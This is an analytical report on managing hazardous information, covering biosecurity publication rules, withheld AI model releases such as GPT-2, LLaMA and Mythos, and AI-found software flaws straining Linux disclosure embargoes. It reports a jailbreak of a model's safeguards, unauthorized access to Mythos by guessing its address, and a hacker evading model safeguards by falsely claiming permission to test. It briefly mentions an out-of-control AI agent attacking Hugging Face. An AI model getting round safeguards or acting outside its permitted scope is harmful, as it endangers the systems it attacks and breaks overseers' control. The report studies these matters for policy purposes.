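"Confronting risks of mirror life" estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would require large investments and several technical advances. A malicious reader could therefore do little with the warning in the near future, while governments and scientists had time to agree on limits. The paper was also meant to reach researchers who might build mirror bacteria without understanding the danger. Co-author Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

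Australian officials had used a similar argument in 2001, after scientists looking for a way to control mice made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Lewis and colleagues report that the government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might make the same kind of change to a more dangerous virus without realising the danger. Secrecy would not prevent such an accident, but a warning might, because the researchers would mean no harm.

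The main objection to publishing a warning is that malicious people can read it too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. According to Lewis and colleagues, the ban showed Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful and inspired Japan's own programme. A long report on mirror bacteria by eminent scientists could have the same effect, and it cannot be withdrawn if the bacteria become easier to make than the scientists expected.

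On balance, the mirror-life warning seems justified. The idea was already public, since *Wired* had published an article in 2010 about the possible dangers of mirror cells. Building one would also take money, specialists and years of work, so funders and laboratories could prevent it by declining to take part. The case for publishing the horsepox paper was weaker on both counts, because it described a method that a well-equipped laboratory could already use. The same reasoning would not support a public warning about a danger that one skilled person could create within a month.

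"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) did not call for an end to all mirror-image chemistry, because mirror molecules may make long-lasting medicines and cannot reproduce by themselves. Some of that research will also make it easier to build a mirror cell, so funders face a difficult decision about how close to that goal the work they support should come.

### Rules on research and publication

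The US government wrote its first general policy on such research in March 2012, as the bird flu dispute was ending. The policy required funding agencies to review federally funded projects that involved any of 15 pathogens or toxins and might produce any of seven dangerous effects. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, finds that the policy would have covered the H5N1 studies. It would not have covered the synthesis of horsepox, because the virus was not on the list and the work was privately funded.

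Holtcamp cites two surveys that suggest such reviews would not slow down all of biology, as some scientists feared they would. In one, reviewers examined 3,444 progress reports submitted to the National Institutes of Health in 2009 and initially flagged 2.9%. In the other, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations, and a closer look found none that could easily be used to harm the public.

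A stricter framework for H5N1 research followed in 2013. It allowed officials to fund work on a more contagious virus only if the same virus could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a virus that could never evolve naturally would prepare people for a danger that only the research was likely to create. Researchers also had to expect to share their results widely, which ruled out projects whose findings would probably need to stay secret.

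Accidents at government laboratories in 2014 led officials to pause funding for some experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted new rules for reviewing such projects. Officials issued a broader policy in May 2024. Epstein criticises it for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle and for leaving out privately funded research, as its predecessors did.

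The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in ways that could seriously affect society. He also asked for a plan to oversee research that receives no federal funding. Officials had 120 days to replace the policy and 90 days to revise the rules requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but officials missed both deadlines.

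None of this settled how to handle a sensitive result once it exists. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still called for reviews before authors submit papers, agreed criteria for removing or delaying details, and secure platforms that would give approved researchers access to high-risk data and record what they used. The NSABB had asked for this kind of controlled access 14 years earlier.

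International rules leave even more to individual countries. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, but Lentzos explains that its negotiators deliberately avoided saying which research should be allowed. The WHO limits how much of the smallpox virus's DNA anyone outside the two authorised laboratories may hold, and some countries have put similar limits into law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require companies to screen DNA orders. These rules mostly control materials, so if one government forbids a scientist to publish, a competitor abroad may still be allowed to.

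### Restricting the data that AI models learn from

Some recent proposals would control access to data before anyone has written a paper or trained a model. AI tools for biology are trained on large amounts of data, and the most worrying data link a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads or how ill it makes people. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares Carter and Butchello's plan for controlling access to the tools with *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a *Science* article about the data. The article proposes sorting data into levels by risk, much as laboratories sort pathogens, and leaving the great majority open.

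Some developers already leave hazardous data out of training voluntarily. Evo 2 is an openly available model trained on the genomes of many species, but its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This made the model worse at working with those viruses, including for harmless purposes such as vaccine research. Excluding the data gives lasting protection only if they are hard to get elsewhere, because people who download an open model can train it further.

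Restrictions are most likely to work on data that nobody has yet released. Millions of genetic sequences are already in public databases, and people around the world have copies. New measurements of how pathogens behave come from relatively few specialised laboratories, whose funders could require managed access from the start. But a funder would have to recognise the hazard before the experiment, and other laboratories could still make the same measurements and publish them.

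## AI models withheld or released in stages

A developer that has trained an AI model that could do harm has to decide who may use it. Such a model resembles other hazardous information, as do the biological models that Carter and Butchello studied, because people can copy its weights or build an equivalent. Copying a leading model costs almost nothing, even though training it costs millions of dollars. Building an equivalent is easier for people who know that such a model works, particularly if the developer has described how it made the original.

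Rivals can learn even from a model they can only use remotely. In distillation, a company sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its models. Keeping the weights on the developer's own computers therefore only partly protects a model that the public can use.

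A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous than any one flaw because its owner can use it to find thousands. Patching those flaws does not remove the model's ability to find more.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to write false news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a paper about the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It also withheld the training data and training code.

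OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Between releases it gave the larger versions to a few outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked readers to rate the credibility of articles written by the models. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model, so the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than the August version's.

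Others built their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full-sized model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish a full-sized version he had built. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his model turned out to be much weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students from Brown University, published a full-sized replica that did about as well as GPT-2 on several standard tests. They had collected similar web pages and used about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

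The replica appeared 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI released the full model, so OpenAI's head start was about six months at most. The chip maker Nvidia had already described a model of the same general design and more than five times the size, but did not release the weights. OpenAI's paper helped the students a great deal by setting out the design and explaining how to choose the web pages. Six months is therefore how long rediscovery took with hints, and inventing the model without the paper would probably have taken longer.

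OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse during the staged release of GPT-2. It found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no working code for this and no actual cases. When it released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but warned that more reliable models would be more tempting to misuse. The fear of misuse seems to have been exaggerated for GPT-2 itself, since no wave of false news followed the full release. OpenAI's monitoring is weaker evidence of this, because a careful propagandist would not have discussed the work on a forum.

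### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a different kind of control when it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and invited researchers to apply for the weights. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing them on through file-sharing networks. Within another week a programmer had a version running on a laptop.

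LLaMA leaked after seven days, but that does not measure how hard it was to build, since whoever posted the link only had to copy a file. Replication took longer. In June, more than three months after Meta's announcement, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released OpenLLaMA, which reproduced the smaller LLaMA models from public data. They did not reproduce the largest model.

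Meta could have prevented the leak by giving researchers only remote access, but this would not have stopped the Berkeley team, which worked from Meta's published description. Meta could have slowed that team only by publishing less about its methods, which would not have prevented the leak.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 the main concern was hacking. AI Central reports that in late March a badly configured system at Anthropic exposed internal documents about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) quotes the company's view that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely.

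Anthropic instead gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits to use the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

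OpenAI restricted a cyber model of its own within days. By early May, vetted defenders could use versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, while the public versions had strict ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web, which cites a Bloomberg report of 21 April, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating.

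This was a failure of managed access, but a less lasting one than Meta's. The group could use Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the gap, but nobody could end access for people who had already downloaded LLaMA.

### How soon others caught up

Anthropic expected that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-5.5 had come close. AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, a difference too small to be strong evidence that Mythos Preview is better.

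That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had managed before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and estimated that the version Glasswing members used was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, so OpenAI had narrowed the gap within weeks but had not closed it.

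In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement, to a small group of vetted partners. It also released Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Reuters describes Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. The public could therefore use a model of this class about two months after Anthropic withheld the first one, but could not easily use it for hacking.

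Attackers would get the most from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards or monitoring. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. The seven-month figure came from simulated networks.

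The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and their models improved quickly over the following months:

- **July.** Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The American counterpart of AISI, CAISI (2026), reported with AISI that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. In a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.
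- **August.** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By the company's figures, it scored 84.5% on a test of confirming flaws in code, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% against 78.0% on a test of building attacks, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.
- **November.** Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one.

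*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, anyone could download a model with similar hacking skills. Because Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, the head start that began in April lasted about seven months, near the short end of Anthropic's estimate.

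| Withheld model | What others obtained | When | Time since announcement or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A replica anyone could download | August 2019 | 189 days |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | The original weights, through a leak | March 2023 | 7 days |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Replicas of the smaller models | June 2023 | More than 3 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, nearly as capable, with guardrails for the public | By 30 April 2026 | 23 days |
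| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights | November 2026 | About 5 months |

Anthropic's announcement may have hurried its rivals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks and presented it as a challenge to Mythos. But Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview no special security training, and that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Other developers were making the same kind of improvements. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Competitors would probably have reached this level soon even if Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely secret.

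### What defenders did with the time

The case for withholding a model depends on defenders being able to use the head start, which AISI calls "preparation time".

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It warns that extra spending on searches may explain much of the rise, because earlier models could already find many flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but the maintainers had already searched its code with other AI tools.

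Repairs came more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 97, or 6%, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). This count leaves out repairs that Glasswing members made to their own products. The maintainers also had six weeks at most, while many embargoes allow 90 days. Still, it shows that a 23-day head start would have been nearly useless to open-source projects. Seven months is long enough to repair software with active maintainers and automatic updates, but too short for a hospital or power company that must replace old equipment.

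In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies the new bottleneck as checking, reporting and patching flaws. More access to the model only partly helps, because Mythos Preview can write patches but somebody has to review each one and persuade users to install it.

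### The case against restriction

Z.ai argued in August that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few companies. Anthropic's own figures support part of this argument. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack by an out-of-control OpenAI agent. Defenders therefore benefit from models they can run without anyone's permission.

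Restriction also gives governments a single place to intervene. According to Axios, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in the spring that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access in one evening, while users of open-weight models were unaffected. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports letting the government block unsafe models but objects that this order followed no transparent process. The government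 later lifted the controls on Mythos 5.

A broader argument for openness comes from computer security, where experts have long distrusted "security by obscurity", or protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this distrust to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole the design. When outsiders can examine a system, they find weaknesses that its makers then fix. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make attacks harder, and they see value in coordinated disclosure.

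Kerckhoffs's principle supports releasing restricted models less strongly than it supports open software. Kerckhoffs was writing about the system under attack, whereas Mythos is a tool for attacking other systems. Publishing its weights would let outsiders study the model but would not repair vulnerable hospital computers. Hall and colleagues also cite Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. In 2026 the developers already had more reports than they could handle.

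Uren (2026) raises a more practical objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with two older closed models. The hacker told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation and the other flagged nine. Uren concludes that a model cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate test without knowing what the user intends, so governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems.

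This is a good argument against relying on safeguards alone, but it also supports vetting users, which is the best available way to judge their intentions. A delay can also help even if the battle can't be won. If a company can patch its products in three months, seven months without an unguarded Mythos gives it time to do so.

Nobody knows how much harm the delay prevented. Early in the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the weights in April (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). He thought GLM-5.3 had already matched Mythos, and little had happened in the month after its release. But GLM-5.3 scored lower at building attacks, which makes it a poor substitute for Mythos. Then came "Black October", a wave of announcements of critical flaws in popular software. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he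 was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly and turbulent adjustment. The wave showed that defenders still had much to repair six months after Project Glasswing began, and they would have had at least as much to repair in April.

Z.ai chose a compromise with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards while selected partners used it. That is enough time to discover that a model is dangerous, but not to patch much of what it can attack. An AI governance researcher told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic require.

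Anthropic has widened access without releasing the model weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and biologists can currently apply to use Mythos 5.2, the least restricted model, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic can still change the safeguards or cut off a customer, but it can't do either to the attackers who now use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

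## AI tools that find the same software flaws at the same time

In spring 2026 the developers of Linux were receiving reports of the same flaws from several people at once. The core of Linux, the kernel, controls a computer's hardware and what each program may do. People who find a security flaw in it have traditionally written to a private mailing list, whose members arrange a repair before the flaw becomes public. On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made this list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a post that Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes. The list's members were spending their time forwarding messages or replying that somebody had fixed the flaw a week or a month earlier. The private list made the duplication worse because people reporting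 flaws could not see each other's messages.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". It still tells reporters to withhold the reproducer (the code that triggers the flaw) and let maintainers ask for it privately.

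On 6 May, Torvalds had proposed treating these bugs as public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, agreed, and Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles reports on the list, drafted the new passage. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April, Tarreau recalled that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and duplicates had begun to arrive daily.

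### Copy Fail and the flaw that followed it

The incident that became the main example in the debate began on 29 April, when attack code appeared for Copy Fail, a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux computer take full control of the machine. The security firm Theori had found the flaw with its own AI tools, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. By 1 May the US government had added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers were using.

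Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, quickly saw that the fix for Copy Fail left related flaws open. He reported one to the private kernel list on 29 April and another on 30 April. He also posted proposed fixes on a public mailing list, because Linux developers review code changes in public. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, a blog post by jefftk (2026), explains that this was normal practice. Kim told only the private list how serious the flaws were, and outsiders were expected to overlook the fixes among all the other changes.

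Nine hours after Kim's second report, Kuan-Ting Chen reported the same flaw to the private list, with a reproducer. Some accounts mistakenly attribute this nine-hour gap to Copy Fail, an earlier flaw. The faulty code dated from January 2017. If two finders had each been equally likely to report it at any time since then, the chance of their reports coming within nine hours of each other would have been about 1 in 4,500.

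The obvious explanation is that Copy Fail had just shown everyone what kind of mistake to look for and roughly where. Kim's proposed fix also became public that day, so Chen could have seen it, although *Dirty Frag* (Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, 2026), which reconstructs the timeline, describes the second report as independent. Rediscovery therefore took nine hours with a hint, and a flaw that nobody had pointed to would probably have taken longer to rediscover.

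On 4 May Chen posted a better fix, which developers merged into the public networking code on 7 May. Kim alerted the distributions (organisations such as Red Hat and Ubuntu that package Linux for users) only after the merge. Their embargo was to last until 12 May, but they agreed that Kim would publish everything immediately if a third party published first.

The embargo lasted less than a day. A security developer, Brad Spengler, publicly remarked that the merged fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. A programmer who uses the name SiCk then deduced the flaw from the fix and published working attack code. Kim released his own account at 19:02 UTC, according to the time stamp in Link's reply (2026), and warned that no distribution had a patch. Twelve minutes later, a Red Hat employee asked for the flaw's official identifier. By 08:56 the next morning, Kroah-Hartman (2026) had reported an identifier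 and a fix for the second flaw Kim had reported, but the first still had no fix in the kernel. AlmaLinux already had a patched version, while most other distributions were still preparing theirs. Meanwhile, users could protect themselves by disabling parts of the kernel, which broke some encrypted connections.

People first took the publication for a leak. About four hours after Kim's post, SiCk (2026) wrote to a public security list to deny any contact with the people under embargo, and apologised to Kim. Sam James (2026), a Gentoo developer, welcomed the correction because several people had been confused, and added that the case showed how quickly people now turn a fix into an attack. SiCk also told iTNews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into", and said that no AI had been involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

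The incident is weaker evidence about AI than its prominence in the debate suggests. AI helped find Copy Fail, and that discovery set off the search for related flaws, but a person broke the embargo by reading a public fix.

Laovakul and Pawanawiwat argue that the embargo protected only Kim's attack code, since anyone on the public list could read about the flaw. The distributions fared worst, because they learned of the danger a week after the first fixes appeared in public. Under the kernel's rules, reporters should not contact the distributions' list until maintainers have accepted a fix, which contributed to the delay. A warning on 30 April would have given the distributions an extra week, and the list's 14-day limit would not have expired before 12 May. An earlier warning would also have given more people the chance to leak the flaw.

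### How common the duplicates are

Other projects were also receiving duplicate reports. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, a program that lets Linux and Windows computers share files, wrote in May that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" reached the project more than once. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that several independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Kroah-Hartman saw duplicate reports of kernel flaws arrive in the few days it takes to merge a fix.

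These are the impressions of busy maintainers, who did not publish counts. Duplicates are also easier to remember than flaws reported only once. Some of the repeats that annoyed Torvalds came after a public fix, so the later reporters may have taken a hint from the fix or run their tools on an old version of the code.

Tarreau (2026) came closest to a count in a reply in the discussion about the new rule, estimating about one duplicate a day over the previous week, with up to two for some bugs. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, duplicates made up 10% to 20% of them. That is not far from what Herr and colleagues found before AI tools were common, when 12.7% of flaws had more than one finder. The main change is that the kernel's duplicates now arrive within days, whereas earlier duplicates could arrive at any point in the weeks or months before a patch.

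Bagnall's figure of one third is hard to convert into a rediscovery rate because he did not say what period it covers. The table shows how much the implied rate depends on that period, assuming the rate is constant.

| Length of embargo | Chance of no second report, if a third of flaws recur within 90 days | Chance of no second report, if a third recur within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% | 82% |
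| 14 days | 94% | 67% |
| 30 days | 87% | 42% |
| 90 days | 67% | 7% |

Under either assumption a one-week embargo usually holds. A 90-day embargo is a reasonable risk in one case and almost hopeless in the other.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other AI models could rediscover 95 published flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system in eight open-source projects. AISLE gave the old, vulnerable code to ten small or inexpensive models and let each try four times. The best model found 65 of the flaws. When the models first prepared a briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 of the others.

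The test was easier than a real search because it directed the models to specific files, usually about 900 lines of code. It also used only flaws that an AI system had already found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), a smaller test, gave each of three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, succeeding in 5 of its 18 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. Other people's models can therefore rediscover many flaws found by AI, but a given model may not find a given flaw on request.

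### Why the searches converge

People who use the same tools tend to find the same flaws easy to spot. AI strengthens this effect, because thousands of people can now give nearly the same instructions to the same few models.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how alike these searches are. They ran ten models on the code of 20 open-source projects as it stood at the start of 2025, and compared the results with 2,457 bugs of all kinds, not only security flaws, that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. No model found more than 21% of these bugs. Most of the other problems the models reported were real, but maintainers had not fixed them. The models favoured small local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input. Even within the same type of bug, separate runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, typically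 overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

A flaw that one AI tool finds is of a kind that other AI tools also look for, and ordinary maintenance is slow to remove it. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs their models reported would stay unfixed for at least ten years. If a person finds a flaw through an unusual line of thought, it may still take much longer for anyone else to find it.

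AI tools find only some of the same flaws, even when somebody runs the same model twice. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws from two runs of a model appeared in both, depending on the model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with a conventional scanner, which looks for known patterns. When a model and the scanner found the same flaw, the model found it in all five identical runs 85% of the time. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in all five runs, though some of those reports may have been false alarms. This suggests that AI models, like human researchers, almost all find the same group of easy flaws and find a larger group by luck.

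Luck matters less when searching is cheap, because a flaw that any one run is likely to miss will probably turn up in at least one of many runs. In the *PROBE* tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash examined all 20 projects for $73 and found more of the maintainers' bugs than GPT-5.4 did for $655. Simecek and colleagues found that twelve passes shared among three cheap models recovered 70 of the 95 flaws in their study for $66.

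Tarreau drew the same conclusion from experience. He argued that a determined person could run a small model several times and eventually succeed, so restricting the strongest models would mostly slow the people seeking protection. When he asked a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in the Linux kernel's networking code, it found a recently published flaw without any hint. The benchmark only partly supports him. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in projects written in C, the kernel's main language, and the typical model found only 31% of the C flaws in four passes.

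AI can also recognise a flaw from its repair. jefftk showed three leading models the fix that SiCk had read and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three classified it as one. When he removed the description and left only the changed lines, Gemini rated this as certain, GPT as probable and Claude as improbable. He ran each test once and did not try any harmless changes, so the models might also flag many of those. But a person who reads every change to Linux needs only a rough filter, and checking each change becomes more worthwhile as the number of security fixes rises.

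Training on users' conversations is a less convincing explanation for the duplicates. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation started a mailing-list thread about AI and embargoes. Stanley feared that AI companies train their models on what users tell them, so that a flaw one person discusses with a model becomes easier for the next person to find. According to iTNews, Dahlman answered that embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model. Training on conversations might matter for flaws that stay secret for a year, but it can't explain duplicates that arrive on the same day.

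### The argument over embargoes

Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that AI had found, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo. Tarreau had already stopped. He now removes unneeded details from the description of a fix, then merges and releases the fix. "Embargoes now play against security," he wrote, because users stay exposed while the people who know about a flaw wait. In May Coopersmith listed the maintainers of the kernel and of three widely used DNS servers as also leaning against embargoes.

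When duplicate reports are common, publishing a flaw lets other reporters see that it has already been found, allows more developers to work on the repair, and saves maintainers from answering the same message several times. Torvalds considered handling AI-found bugs privately a waste of time for everybody.

Joshua Peisach objected to the proposed rule during the kernel discussion. He accepted that anyone could find such a bug in theory, but thought announcing it would draw many people's attention to something only a few knew about. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard. Tarreau answered that a flaw found by AI is proof that AI can find it, and that criminals might have been using it for weeks. He added that withholding the reproducer would at least slow unskilled attackers, who he thought do the most damage.

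Tarreau's reply shows that rediscovery is possible but doesn't show that it has happened. In the benchmarks, flaws ranged from those every model found to those most models missed, but the kernel's rule treats them all alike. Keeping the reproducer private, as he suggests, may also give only brief protection. The kernel's own documentation says that AI tools can often write a reproducer, so an attacker with a public description and a good model may soon have one.

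Others would keep embargoes but shorten them. jefftk favours very short embargoes and thinks they will have to get shorter over time. He argues that long embargoes create a false sense that there is no hurry and limit who can help with the fix, while AI lets defenders finish within embargoes that would once have been too short to be useful. The kernel's rules still allow a short embargo for flaws that are not public. It starts once a robust fix exists and lasts up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and it can be used only to test the fix and coordinate its release.

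According to iTNews, Dahlman doubts that shorter embargoes solve the real problem. AI has made flaws much easier to find and report, but has not made patching easier or faster to the same degree. In March the bounty company HackerOne paused a programme because open-source maintainers could not keep up with discoveries. If a hospital needs two months to test and install an update, reducing the embargo from 90 days to seven lets it start earlier but does not shorten those two months.

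Bagnall made the main argument for keeping some coordination. If AI can turn a patch or an announcement into an attack within hours, the first distribution to release a patch endangers the users of all the others, so releasing together matters more than before. He added that how much this matters depends on how worried people are about opportunistic attackers with little skill. Melissa Hathaway wants governments to take part too. Her article, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for national and international coordination of large-scale patching and for investment in automated repair.

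Bagnall also suspected that no single rule would suit every project. He knew engineers whose full-time job seemed to be planning upgrades of one complicated system, while their own computers updated smaller programs automatically. Publishing a fix immediately works better for programs that update themselves than for systems that take months to upgrade.

The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because coordinating a release does not require a long period of secrecy. Developers could prepare a fix quickly, tell all the distributions at the same time and release it together a few days later. A fallback like the one Kim agreed to is also sensible, since Kim's gave defenders a full and accurate account within hours of SiCk's publication. The plan is harder for Linux, whose developers normally review fixes in public, so the embargo effectively begins to fail when the first proposed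 fix appears.

### Whether attackers find them too

Duplicates matter for security mainly as a sign that attackers could be finding the same flaws. So far there is little evidence of a surge in attacks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, combined two lists of flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. It could confirm attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3% (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). One list tracked Anthropic's disclosures, including those from Project Glasswing. By VulnCheck's count, 126 of Anthropic's findings had become published flaws, and attackers had used one of them.

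The number of published flaws across all software rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly confirmed as exploited rose only 10%. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence, though he expects the situation to develop as more people gain access to the strongest models.

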